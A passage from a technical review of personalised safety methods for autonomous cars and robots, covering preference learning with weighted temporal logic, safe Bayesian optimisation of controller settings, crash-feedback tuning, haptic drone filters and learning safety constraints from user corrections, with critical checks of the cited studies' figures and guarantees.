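The comparison leaves out a simple alternative. A designer could discard every ride that breaks the rule and let a Bradley–Terry model rank the rest. Like weighted logic, this would never choose a ride that breaks the rule. Krupa and colleagues' predictive controller similarly combines a learned objective with fixed constraints. The advantage of weighted logic is that one formula supplies both the check and the score, including for rules about order and timing.

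### Twelve questions in place of fifty

*Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 follow-up by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, reduced the number of comparisons by choosing each question for its expected information gain. The software starts with a large set of random weightings, all equally likely. It updates their probabilities after each answer and stops when one weighting reaches 99% probability or the questions run out.

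With simulated users who never made mistakes, the software needed a median of 10 questions in both scenarios, compared with about 25 when it chose questions at random. For the human study, professional racing drivers recorded 17 rule-abiding rides per scenario in a driving simulator, following cues such as "aggressive" or "cautious". Eleven people then sat in the simulator and compared rides within each scenario, one passing a pedestrian and the other overtaking a car. They answered at most 12 questions per scenario, plus three to check the result, which took less than 20 minutes.

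The learned weights matched 79% of the check answers, compared with 50% for guessing. These questions were probably easier than average, because each compared the ride the software ranked highest with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked or a random one. In the 17 of 21 cases where the software reached its confidence threshold, the weights matched 86% of the answers. In three of the other four cases, they matched at most one of the three answers. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, and a designer could respond to it by keeping the factory setting until the user has answered more questions.

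The 99% confidence means only that one of the sampled weightings fits much better than the rest. The software can assign high confidence to that weighting even if none of them describes the user well, so 99% confidence is consistent with 86% agreement.

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replaced random sampling with an optimiser that searches for the weights that reproduce the most answers. Products of weights make this problem hard, so they took logarithms to turn the products into sums. They tested the method on Formula 1 results from Monza, where the score had to rank cars by finishing position. Among cars that finished, the method ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly in the training races, against 86.7% for random sampling. In the 2025 race, which was not used for training, it ordered 81.7% correctly, against 82.5%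 for random sampling.

When the researchers included cars that failed to start or finish, the optimiser did better on the new race, with 85.3% accuracy against 78.8%. But when they removed lap times from the formula, its accuracy on that race fell to 64.7%, despite reaching 90.2% in training. If these results carry over to passengers, whose answers are noisier than race results, the choice of formula may matter more than finding the best weights.

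### From a ranking to a moving car

The proof is about how trajectories are ranked, but a passenger is safe only if the car drives a good one. A planner can produce a trajectory by searching for the one with the highest weighted score. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay did this for a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions, avoid a third and finish in a fourth. They learned the weights from five comparisons, and reversing one answer visibly changed the path.

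A negative score alone won't rule out a violation if the planner also optimises other objectives. In the example with the pedestrian, a weight of 0.001 on distance gives ride C a score of −0.0005, only 0.0025 below ride B. A planner that adds this score to a reward for saving time could easily choose ride C, just as a finite penalty let the car stop beyond the line. The planner therefore needs "score above zero" as a hard constraint, and even then it can find a plan only if some possible trajectory satisfies the rule.

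The researchers included this constraint in another 2024 study, which aimed to generate custom, natural and safe driving, according to the project page *Safe Preference Learning*. The planner balanced the learned score against closeness to a recording of the person's own driving. In a pilot, three of four people preferred their recording to the planned ride because the recording seemed smoother. One likely reason is that the planner used a simplified model of the car, so the simulated car couldn't follow the plan exactly.

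In that pilot, the error made the ride jerky, but such an error could also break a safety rule. If a plan passes 2.3 metres from a pedestrian and the car strays half a metre towards them, it passes at 1.8 metres and breaks the 2-metre rule. To prevent this, the engineer has to compare the largest expected error with the actual margin in metres. The weighted score can't be used for this because learning has rescaled it differently for each user.

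In the simulator study, one participant's fourth-favourite ride broke the rule once the researchers added a little random noise to the signal, and it dropped to the bottom of the ranking. This shows that the method responds to violations, as the researchers say, but the ride may have failed only because the noise kept the speed from reading exactly zero. Real speed sensors would cause the same problem. A working system therefore needs a tolerance, such as treating anything below 0.1 m/s as stopped, but too large a tolerance would permit a rolling stop.

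### Who checks the rule?

The guarantee covers only what the formula states. In the simulator study, the pedestrian scenario included a stop sign, and the researchers describe the traffic rule as stopping before the sign and keeping a safe distance from the pedestrian. Their formula requires the car to keep at least 2 metres away and to stand still for one second at some point, but it leaves out the sign's position. A car that passed the sign and stopped further on could therefore satisfy the formula. The formula for the overtaking scenario also leaves out that scenario's speed limit.

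These gaps may not have affected the participants, who saw only rides by professional drivers. But a planner that searches for the highest score could exploit the gaps, and the result would still count as safe under the proof.

People often miss such gaps. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal specification methods, to check STL rules for a game of capture the flag. For each rule, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. Only 45% of answers were correct. When a rule permitted a losing plan, participants missed this more often than they noticed it, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped, but presenting the rule as English text or a decision tree made no detectable difference.

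Later evidence on reading logic is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to write and interpret logical queries about a simulated car. Most did well, but some misunderstood the constraints and tended to ignore them. The task was also easier, because understanding a query about one behaviour doesn't require imagining every behaviour that a rule would allow.

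Writing the formula takes expertise too. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that translating requirements from ordinary language takes considerable skill, and that language models can help but make errors, so they need accurate human supervision. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay acknowledge this dependence on experts and plan to use language models for the translation. A sensible check would be to have software generate varied trajectories that satisfy the formula and ask traffic experts whether any are dangerous.

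### Rules that don't fit the person

A correctly written rule can still be wrong for a particular user. The comfort limits in the simulator study allow accelerations up to 10 m/s², which almost any ordinary drive satisfies. Much gentler braking could hurt a passenger recovering from spinal surgery. The software may learn from her answers to rank gentle stops higher, but it is only guaranteed to stay within the 10 m/s² limit.

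Engineers can meet this objection by joining a personal rule to the shared one with "and". The combined score is the smaller of the two rules' scores, so the personal rule can forbid more behaviour but can't permit anything the shared rule forbids. A doctor could limit braking to 2 m/s² for this passenger without putting pedestrians at risk, provided the car drives slowly enough to stop in time.

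A safety rule and a user's personal braking limit sometimes conflict. If a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car has to brake at 3.75 m/s² to stop in time. With a strict personal limit of 2 m/s², no plan can satisfy both rules, so engineers have to decide in advance which one to relax. It should normally be the personal limit, since keeping to it would mean hitting the child.

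Rules can also be too cautious. A car that must stay 2 metres from pedestrians could get stuck in a narrow street where people walk 1.5 metres away. Engineers can write an exception for driving at walking pace, and regulators can examine it before anyone uses it. This is slower than letting the car learn from one passenger's complaints, but it prevents an impatient passenger from reducing everyone else's protection.

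A drawback of this reply is that a user who finds the car too cautious may switch off the automation and roll through the stop sign herself. Karagulle and colleagues expect personalisation to make this less likely, but they showed participants only legal rides, so they couldn't observe how someone who wants a rolling stop reacts to being overruled.

The case for a fixed rule is stronger when the rule protects other people, as a stop sign does, than when the risk falls mainly on the user. Someone wearing an exoskeleton may reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of stumbling to walk faster, and a rule written for the most cautious wearer would deny her that choice.

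## Letting users tune how cautious the controller is

A fixed safety rule can make a machine useless if the software that enforces it leaves too large a margin for error. Suppose a robot 40 cm wide has to walk between two boxes that are 120 cm apart, which leaves 40 cm on each side. Its camera may misplace a box by 15 cm, its legs may carry it 15 cm off course, and computing delays may add another 15 cm. If an engineer adds up these worst cases, the robot needs 45 cm on each side, so it stops at a gap it could nearly always pass through. If the errors are independent, they seldom all peak in the same direction. A more realistic margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, 26 cm, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid the boxes.

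Cosner and colleagues let the user help decide how much of the guarantee to give up. The rule that the robot must not walk into an obstacle stays the same, but the user's answers change how much error the safety filter accounts for. The user can judge a setting only after the robot has tried it, and some settings may be dangerous to try.

Researchers have two main approaches to this problem. Strictly safe learning tries only settings that are provably safe under stated assumptions. Safety-aware learning avoids settings that the user would probably call unsafe, but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them all.

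### Growing outward from a known safe start

The best-known strictly safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe, and a score that must never fall below a minimum. For a walking robot, the score could be the smallest gap to an obstacle during a trial. The software fits a Gaussian process to the measured scores and repeats four steps:

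1. It calculates an interval for each setting that should contain the true score.
2. It certifies new settings that are close enough to a setting with a good score.
3. Among the certified settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might help to certify more.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval.

The second step relies on a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the score can change when the setting changes by one unit. Suppose a caution setting runs from 0 to 10, and the gap must be at least 0.2 metres. At setting 8, the lower end of the interval for the gap is 1 metre. If the software assumes L is 0.4 metres per unit, it can certify everything down to setting 6, where it calculates a gap of at least 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres. But if the gap can shrink by 0.6 metres per unit, the robot may hit the obstacle at setting 6.

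Sui and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with a probability the designer chooses, every trial is safe and the search ends close to the best setting it can reach. The search can't cross an unsafe region, so if settings 6 to 10 are safe, 4 and 5 are unsafe, and the user's favourite is 2, SafeOpt will never find that favourite.

The proof also depends on how wide the intervals are. Sui and colleagues make each interval √β standard deviations wide on either side of the estimate, with

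β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ).

Here B limits how irregular the score function can be (its squared norm), γ measures how much the trials could reveal about the function, t is the trial number and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With B = 1, γ = 1, t = 10 and δ = 5%, the interval extends 211 standard deviations each way, which is so wide that it would certify almost nothing.

Engineers therefore use narrower intervals. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its relatives replaced the proven width with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations. This removes the safety guarantee. A newer formula gives valid intervals only slightly wider than the rule of thumb, but it still needs a correct value for B, and they know of no way to get one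 from ordinary engineering knowledge. In their simulations, setting B too low led to significant safety violations.

Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on measurement noise. Engineers can sometimes estimate these from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating B. It instead estimates B from the data and gives its own safety proof.

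Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 hardware studies for *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, and think the method can still produce usefully cautious behaviour as a rule of thumb, even without the proof. But they also cite a study in which a badly chosen statistical model led to safety violations.

SafeOpt is also limited when the feedback comes from people, because it needs a number for each trial and a comparison doesn't provide one. Engineers can partly avoid this by measuring safety with sensors. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to safety scores that are separate from performance, so a setting doesn't have to be pleasant to count as safe.

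### Safety-aware learning, step by step

Cosner and colleagues use SA-LineCoSpar ("safety-aware LineCoSpar"), named after an earlier algorithm for tuning how exoskeletons walk. Users compare trials, say which they prefer, and label each one "safe" or "unsafe". The software fits one utility to both kinds of answer, using the Gaussian-process model described earlier.

In the first round, the robot tries three random settings. Each later round goes as follows:

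1. The software updates its estimates and finds the best setting so far.
2. It draws a line in a random direction through that setting and collects the settings closest to the line. It adds every setting that the robot has already tried.
3. From this list, it removes each setting whose estimated utility, minus half a standard deviation, is not above the safety threshold.
4. It draws a random utility function that is plausible given the answers so far, and picks the remaining setting that this function ranks highest. It does this three times.
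5. The robot tries the three settings, and the user compares and labels them.

The robot's filter has four adjustable numbers, which form a grid of 10 × 11 × 11 × 11 = 13,310 settings. A table of how every setting correlates with every other would have 177 million entries. Including only the settings on one line through the grid and a few dozen earlier trials keeps the table tiny, which saves computing time. New lines in new directions gradually cover more of the grid.

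The random draw in step 4 is called Thompson sampling. It often selects a setting with a good estimate, but occasionally selects one with a mediocre and very uncertain estimate, so the software keeps improving its uncertain estimates.

Step 3 makes the method cautious. A setting at the edge of the permitted group has an estimated utility half a standard deviation above the threshold. If the model is right, there is a 31% chance that the setting's true utility is below the threshold. If all three trials in a round were at the edge and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be 67%. The risk is usually lower because most candidate settings are further from the edge. Requiring a margin of one standard deviation would reduce the 31% to 16%, and a margin of two would reduce it to 2.3%.

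Even half a standard deviation excludes many settings at first, because Cosner and colleagues set the threshold to zero, which is also the model's initial estimate for every setting. An untried setting doesn't qualify until favourable answers about similar settings have raised its estimate, so this search also spreads outward from settings the user has approved. With the prior and noise from the earlier braking example, a setting needs two "safe" labels to qualify.

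In 50 runs with an artificial utility function, a stricter rule in step 3 led to fewer unsafe trials and only slightly slower learning. The rule does not cover the three random settings in the first round.

### A robot dog between obstacles

Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree A1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, which had to walk between obstacles to a goal. A camera estimated where the obstacles were. The filter changed the commanded speed and turning rate, and another controller moved the legs.

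Four numbers determine how cautious this filter is. As in the earlier example with the car, a larger α lets the robot approach an obstacle faster. A larger φ leaves more room in case the legs don't follow the command exactly. The numbers a and b allow for camera error: a is a fixed allowance, while b adds more when the robot moves or turns faster. If the robot heads straight for an obstacle at distance d and the filter sets its speed v directly, the condition becomes

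v ≤ (α·d − φ − a)/(1 + b).

The researchers ran 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. Each round had three trials, for a total of 120, or 0.9% of the grid. In the simulation, they shifted the measured obstacle positions by 0.1 metres to imitate camera error. With the real robot, they kept running rounds in each place until the user was satisfied.

The table shows the preferred setting after each stage and a conservative setting that the researchers derived from worst-case estimates. The last two columns give the results of the formula above for a robot approaching at its top speed of 0.3 m/s.

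| Setting | α | φ | a | b | Starts to slow | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0651 | 0.485 | 0.51 m away | 0.28 m away |
| After simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.47 m away | 0.37 m away |
| After laboratory trials | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 m away | 0.25 m away |
| After outdoor trials | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.16 m away | 0.10 m away |

In simulation, the robot with the conservative setting was safe but made no progress towards the goal. With the learned setting, it passed between the obstacles, and Cosner and colleagues report only minor safety violations. They also tried the final setting on other arrangements of obstacles.

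The conservative and learned settings differ in all four numbers, so the comparison doesn't show which number made the robot stall. On a direct approach, the robot stops further from the obstacle with the setting learned in simulation than with the conservative one. The user then chose bolder settings at each stage. Her last choice had the largest α on the grid, so she might have chosen a larger one if it had been available.

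The experiment shows that 120 trials can be enough to find a setting that works, and that three-quarters of them can take place in simulation, where a collision damages nothing. It doesn't show how much users differ, because the researchers report a single sequence of trials and describe the judge only as "the user". This user watched the robot rather than riding on it or walking beside it, and people who could get hurt might have wanted a different level of caution.

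### What remains of the guarantee

Cosner and colleagues proved that this filter keeps the robot inside a slightly enlarged safe set if a and b are large enough for the camera's error and the legs follow commands within a known tolerance. They estimated that b had to be 0.485, the value in the conservative setting. But the grid of 13,310 settings that the user could choose from only went up to b = 0.05, so none of them met the condition on b.

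Any setting with φ above zero still gives a weaker guarantee that limits how far the robot can intrude, provided the camera locates every obstacle correctly and the filter always finds a permitted command. The function h, which is roughly the clearance in metres, can't fall below −δ²/(4αφ), where δ is the largest difference between the commanded and actual motion. For the outdoor setting, the limit is half a centimetre when δ is 0.1 m/s and 4.5 cm when δ is 0.3 m/s. The grid also included φ = 0, for which the formula gives no limit.

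The theorem's condition is also stricter than its proof requires. The proof works whenever a + b‖v‖ is at least the required value of a plus 0.485‖v‖, where ‖v‖ combines the forward speed and the turning rate. A large a can therefore make up for a small b if the robot is slow. Cosner and colleagues limited commands to 0.3 m/s and 0.4 radians per second, so ‖v‖ is at most 0.5 and 0.485‖v‖ is at most about 0.24.

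The required a depends on α and φ. For the setting learned in simulation, it is at most 0.10, so the total requirement is at most 0.34. That setting's a is 0.5, which is enough. The outdoor setting provides 0.41 at top speed and needs at most 0.405, so it also passes, but its margin could be as small as 0.005.

Cosner and colleagues don't make this argument, and it is not a full proof. The inequality has to hold for the command the robot receives, and reducing a command to the speed limit after filtering can violate it. A large a also makes it more likely that no permitted command satisfies the filter. But the calculation suggests that a better search would offer the user only the settings where a is at least 0.5. These all meet the inequality and make up more than half of the grid. If engineers also dealt with the other two problems, she could choose freely among these settings without weakening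 the allowance for camera error.

Cosner and colleagues instead defend their approach by treating an unsafe trial as undesirable but not catastrophic, because positive values of the four numbers always give the robot some robustness to error. This is reasonable for a robot that moves at 0.3 m/s among obstacles in a laboratory. But "some" robustness may not be enough, and the search allowed three of the four numbers to be zero. The user's choice after the laboratory trials had b = 0. A 31% chance of an unsafe trial would be unacceptable if the same robot were carrying hot soup past a child.

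### Learning which settings are unacceptable

Other methods learn which settings are bad without using a safety filter. In *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021), the user judges whether each trial was feasible, satisfactory, and better than the best trial so far. A trial is infeasible if anything about it is unacceptable, such as a collision or a controller that computes too slowly. The software estimates the probability that an untried setting is feasible by averaging the earlier feasibility labels, with more weight on trials of similar settings.

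This estimate doesn't account for how little data the software may have. If the first ten trials are all feasible, the average is 100% everywhere, even for settings very different from those tried. The estimate also only adds a penalty to a setting's score, so the setting's appeal can outweigh it, as comfort outweighed the stop line in the earlier braking example. When the feasibility predictions prove inaccurate, the software reduces the penalty to avoid wrongly ruling out good settings, which is sensible in a simulation but risky with a passenger on board.

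Zhu and colleagues ran C-GLISp 100 times on each of three mathematical test problems. On the hardest, its final answer was feasible in 96 runs, compared with 66 for an earlier version that used only comparisons and 33 for a standard preference method. These figures cover only the final answers, not the 100 settings tried in each run, the first 25 of which were random. The extra caution also had a drawback, because the earlier version's feasible answers were typically closer to the optimum.

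They then tuned five numbers in a simulated car's model predictive controller, which had to keep its lane and overtake a slower car. This took 50 trials and 49 comparisons. The final controller drove smoothly, but in the worst case it took 0.079 of the 0.085 seconds available to compute a command, so it could miss its deadline on a slightly slower computer. The paper's first author judged all the trials, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary drivers could give these labels consistently. Zhu and colleagues say the method isn't guaranteed to find the best setting.

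### One button for crashes

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) simplifies the feedback further. Its method, CrashPBO, lets the user compare trials as usual or report a crash. When the user reports a crash, the software records that the crashed trial lost to every successful one. If 16 trials succeed and four crash, four reports produce 64 comparisons that the user did not have to make.

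This saves a lot of effort but magnifies mistakes. If the user accidentally reports a crash, the software may treat that report as 16 separate answers that all agree. Menn and colleagues say their users were consistent and leave the effect of unreliable feedback to future work.

They first tested the method on artificial functions where about half of all settings crashed. The table shows the share of trials that crashed under three ways of pairing settings.

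| What the user compares | Without crash reports | With crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| A new trial with the best so far | 30% | 11% |
| A new trial with the previous one | 34% | 17% |
| Two new trials | 18% | 12% |

The 63% reduction in crashes that the paper highlights comes from the first row. The reduction in the last row is 33%. Performance improved slightly in all three rows.

Menn and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with the usual two standard deviations. When its statistical model was correct, SafeOpt rarely crashed but performed no better than random search. When the model was wrong, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO, even though it received a noisy numerical score for each trial instead of comparisons. This fits Fiedler and colleagues' warning, though Menn and Trimpe worked on both papers.

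In the first hardware test, three lab members each used 15 trials to tune a small quadcopter's backflip. One got a small flip, one a round flip and one a fast flip. Each had two or three crashes. A crashed trial typically took 75 seconds, including the reset, and a successful one took 25 seconds, so avoiding crashes also saves users time.

In a second test, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright. It failed in 4 of 20 trials with crash reports, 8 of 20 without them and 9 of 20 with random settings. With a weight added, it failed in 6, 8 and 12 trials. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The 20 trials took about 15 minutes with a person judging and 5 minutes without.

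Users could also report a crash when they strongly disliked a trial. In a test with a self-balancing robot, three "crashes" were cases where the robot turned too slowly. This makes the button easy to use, but the data then don't show whether a trial was dangerous or merely annoying. Menn and colleagues don't claim a safety guarantee, and they define a crash as something the system can recover from. That definition suits a quadcopter in a laboratory, but it excludes the injuries that matter most with an exoskeleton.

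### Changing how strongly a filter is felt

*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) personalises a safety filter that guides drone pilots without overriding their commands. The filter calculates a safe command, and the control stick pushes towards it with a force proportional to the difference from the pilot's own command.

Two gains, k₁ and k₂, determine when the push begins. For a drone flying straight at a wall at speed v and distance d, the filter wants it to brake at k₂v − k₁d or more. With k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2 and a speed of 4 m/s, the push begins 8 metres from the wall. With k₁ = 2, it begins only at 4 metres. Few pilots could choose these gains directly, so they adjust the forces instead:

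1. The pilot makes a flight with standard gains while the software records it.
2. She replays the flight, watching the video and feeling the forces again, and makes the push stronger or weaker at a few moments.
3. A Gaussian process fills in the forces that she would want between those moments.
4. An optimiser looks for gains that reproduce these forces, with separate gains for different kinds of obstacle if needed.

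This takes little work from the pilot, because a few corrections cover a whole flight. In a simulation, Zhang and Tron used 358 moments from one recorded flight. The learned gains reduced the average squared difference from the desired forces by 23.1%, or by 19.4% when all obstacles shared the same gains. More than three-quarters of the squared difference remained, even on the recording the software learned from. Two gains per kind of obstacle are evidently too few to reproduce everything the pilot asked for.

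In a test with a real drone, the pilot asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker push near another and none near a third. The forces on the next flight matched these requests. But the pilot can't fly exactly the same route twice, so Zhang and Tron present this only as a demonstration. They leave a user study of effort, workload and usability to future work. That study would also need to count collisions, since a pilot who switches off an annoying warning may later miss an obstacle.

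Since the drone never has to follow the filter's command, the usual safety guarantee doesn't apply, whatever the gains. Connecting the filter to the motors wouldn't automatically make it apply, because Zhang and Tron require the gains to be positive and limit their size, but this doesn't rule out overshooting. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 2, a drone that starts braking 4 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, and brakes exactly as much as the formula demands, would end up 27 cm inside the wall. With k₁ = 1 and the same k₂, it would start braking 8 metres away and never reach the wall. To prevent this kind of overshoot, k₂² must be at least 4k₁. A safer design would let the pilot tune the push on the stick and put a second filter, with gains that engineers have checked, between the stick and the motors.

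## Learning the safety constraint itself from the user

An engineer who fixes a traffic rule, or who lets users adjust a filter's caution, still has to specify what is unsafe, which is very hard for some tasks. A robot carrying a tray through a crowded restaurant must not spill anything, but whether it does depends on its speed, how the food is distributed and the people it has to avoid. Diners also disagree about how close the robot may come. Xie and colleagues therefore have the robot learn the constraint from its user, who pushes it or presses a key whenever its motion seems unsafe.

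### How a correction narrows the constraint

Their method, Safe MPC Alignment, keeps the controller's objective fixed and learns the weights in this constraint:

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

Here ξ is the planned trajectory. The features φ are functions that engineers choose in advance, such as the distance to a person, and the r weights θ are unknown. Engineers set a minimum and a maximum value for each weight, so the possible values of θ form an r-dimensional box. Each correction rules out part of the box.

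The simplest case has one weight. Suppose a serving robot must stay at least θ metres from a diner, and engineers know only that θ lies between 0 and 2. The software starts in the middle, with a limit of 1 metre. The objective pulls the robot towards the table, while the logarithmic penalty pushes it away from the limit. Suppose the two balance half a metre outside the limit, so that the robot stops 1.5 metres away. The diner waves it back, and the software draws two conclusions:

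1. Her limit is at least 1 metre. With a limit of exactly 1 metre, the pull and the push cancel out at this spot. Moving back is an improvement only if the push is stronger, which means that the limit is closer to the robot.
2. Her limit is less than 1.5 metres. The method assumes that people correct a robot before it crosses their limit, since correcting a car after a crash is useless.

The remaining range is 1 to 1.5 metres. The software tries 1.25, and the robot stops at 1.75 metres. If the diner now beckons it closer, her limit must be at most 1.25 metres, and the next guess is 1.125. The software uses only the direction of her gesture, not how vigorously she waves.

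With two weights the box is a square, and each correction cuts it along straight lines, leaving a polygon. One of these lines always passes through the current guess. A cut through a guess near the edge might remove only a sliver, so the software fits the largest ellipse it can inside the polygon (an ellipsoid if there are more weights) and takes the centre as its next guess.

### How many corrections the user may have to give

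Xie and colleagues rely on a result that a cut through this centre removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. If every correction is right, the cuts never remove the weights that the user would accept. The remaining volume therefore can't shrink below the volume of those weights, and this limits the number of corrections to

K = ⌈ ln(τᵣρʳ / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r) ⌉.

V₀ is the volume of the starting box, ρ is the radius of a ball of acceptable weights, and τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. The brackets mean rounding up.

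In their first simulation, a pendulum must swing upright without breaking a limit that combines its angle and speed. The two weights lie between −6 and 2, so V₀ is 8² = 64. With ρ = 0.02, the acceptable weights fill an area of π × 0.02² ≈ 0.00126. The formula gives −10.84 / −0.693 = 15.6, which rounds up to 16 corrections. The paper reports 17.28, the result you get if you leave out π.

The difference matters slightly, because ten simulated runs in the paper all finished within 17 corrections, which fits the printed figure but may exceed the correct one. A cut doesn't always remove half of a polygon. If the polygon is a triangle, a line through the ellipse's centre and parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area. If every cut left that much, learning could take 19 corrections, so 16 is a good estimate for two weights but not a strict guarantee.

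A second simulation, with a radius of 0.2, used five weights between −3 and 3 to describe obstacles around a robot arm. The bound is 69 corrections, but the software needed only 25 to 30, because a typical cut removes much more than a fifth of the volume. The table applies the formula to the same range with different numbers of weights.

| Weights | Smallest share each cut removes | Bound for radius 0.2 | Bound for radius 0.1 |
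|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 69 | 85 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 314 | 380 |

Halving the radius to make the constraint finer adds 2 corrections for two weights, about 16 for five and 66 for ten, so the number of extra corrections rises steeply with the number of features. Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the user is satisfied. This keeps the early sessions short, but the first features may be too crude to describe the hazard.

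The method ignores the strength of a correction, and in 50 runs with the pendulum it needed 11.8 corrections on average. A method adapted from earlier work, which took the strength of each correction into account, needed 240.

### Fifteen people and three robots

Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 people at Arizona State University. Participants taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate in one computer game and a robot arm to reach through a slot in another. Each person played each game ten times, giving corrections with keys such as "left" and "up". Finally, they pushed a real robot arm by hand to teach it to pour water from a moving pot into a sink, with five trials each.

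| Task | Successful trials | Corrections in a successful trial | Most corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 89.3% | 15.7 | 25 |
| Arm and slot | 89.3% | 16.5 | 25 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.88 | 15 |

These are good results for people who had never used the method, but the averages leave out the failed trials, in which someone could give 25 corrections and end up with nothing. Xie and colleagues think the real arm needed fewer corrections because pouring can succeed in more ways and because people judge a robot's motion better when they stand next to it. Practice may also have helped, since the same people had taken part in the games.

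The drone's constraint had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Even if the acceptable weights filled a ball of radius 10, the bound would be almost 1,200 corrections, so it can't explain why 16 were enough. A better explanation is that the game tested only a small part of the constraint. A trial counted as a success once the drone had reached its targets six times in a row, and all the targets were higher than the gate. The drone therefore kept approaching the gate's upper edge, and the learned boundary was accurate only there. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the drone would fail if a target were below the gate. They recommend training with more varied targets, which would probably take more corrections.

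The software can also report that the engineers chose the wrong range of weights, because the guesses drift towards the side of the box when no weights inside it match what the user wants. This worked in a simulation with two weights, where learning stopped after seven corrections. But the published algorithm checks for the problem only when it reaches its bound, and a drone trial that ends after 25 corrections would finish before that check.

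All participants could also see the gate and the slot, which were the same for everyone. The games therefore show that people can teach a robot about an obstacle they can see, but not whether the method can capture the differences between diners that motivated it.

### Wrong, late and irrelevant corrections

Most failures came from corrections in the wrong direction. In one drone trial, the user mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could never get the drone back on course, because the software doesn't restore weights it has removed. If 95% of corrections point the right way, all 16 will do so in only 44% of trials. One mistake doesn't always make a trial fail, because it may remove only some of the acceptable weights.

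A late correction can do the same damage. Suppose the diner's limit is 1.6 metres, but she is talking and waves the robot back only when it is 1.5 metres away. The software concludes that her limit is below 1.5 metres and permanently rules out the correct value.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method from the same laboratory that tolerates some wrong answers. It collects comparisons in batches of ten and, with a tolerance of 30%, keeps every candidate that agrees with at least seven of the ten answers. The researchers tested it on objectives rather than constraints, with a computer program answering in place of a person. When 30% of the answers were wrong, a simulated walking robot scored 417, compared with 277 for a standard method and 473 for a controller that knew the true objective.

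The guarantee holds only if no batch contains more mistakes than the designer allowed for. If a person answers correctly 73% of the time, a batch of ten contains more than three mistakes 27% of the time. Over five batches, the chance of at least one such batch is 80%. Allowing for more mistakes helps, but the researchers expect it to require more questions, because each batch then rules out less.

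Some corrections have nothing to do with safety. The diner may wave the robot back because it is blocking her view, but *Safe MPC Alignment* treats the objective as known, so the software will still respond by moving the safety boundary. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises other constraint-learning methods for a similar assumption, since people's preferences usually mix several aims that have not been separated in advance.

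Until learning ends, the robot may follow a wrong constraint, and the user's safeguard is to press an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe position. This works in a game, but an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre in the second a person might take to react. The published algorithm also learns nothing from these stops, although they are the clearest sign that the constraint is wrong.

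Researchers can reduce the risk by making early mistakes harmless. Xie and colleagues sealed the pot's nozzle while participants were teaching the arm. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) used a simulated arm because some of the methods it compared made the arm move erratically. Its 12 participants corrected the arm with spoken or written language. Testing in simulation can't show whether users would feel safe beside a real arm.

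### Learning a limit from what people avoid

Software can also learn a constraint from demonstrations, without the machine first doing something alarming. In inverse constraint learning, the software is given the objective and recordings of an expert pursuing it safely. If the expert passes up something the objective rewards, the software infers that a constraint forbids it. For example, if drivers crossing a forest always go round a spot on the shortest route, there may be a tree there.

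Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that under ideal conditions the software learns all the states from which the expert can no longer avoid a collision, rather than a map of the trees. Suppose the car from the earlier braking examples, which needs 15 metres to stop, is heading for a tree and has no room to steer. Once it is less than 15 metres away, it will hit the tree. No safe recording contains such a state, so the recordings can't show whether the driver was avoiding the tree itself or the 15 metres in front of it.

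The learned region therefore depends on the machine as well as the hazard. On a wet road, the same car needs 18.75 metres, and a safety filter that reused the old region would act too late. A planner could still avoid the tree if it had a correct model of the new conditions and planned far enough ahead. Moving a constraint from a sluggish machine to an agile one restricts the agile machine more than necessary.

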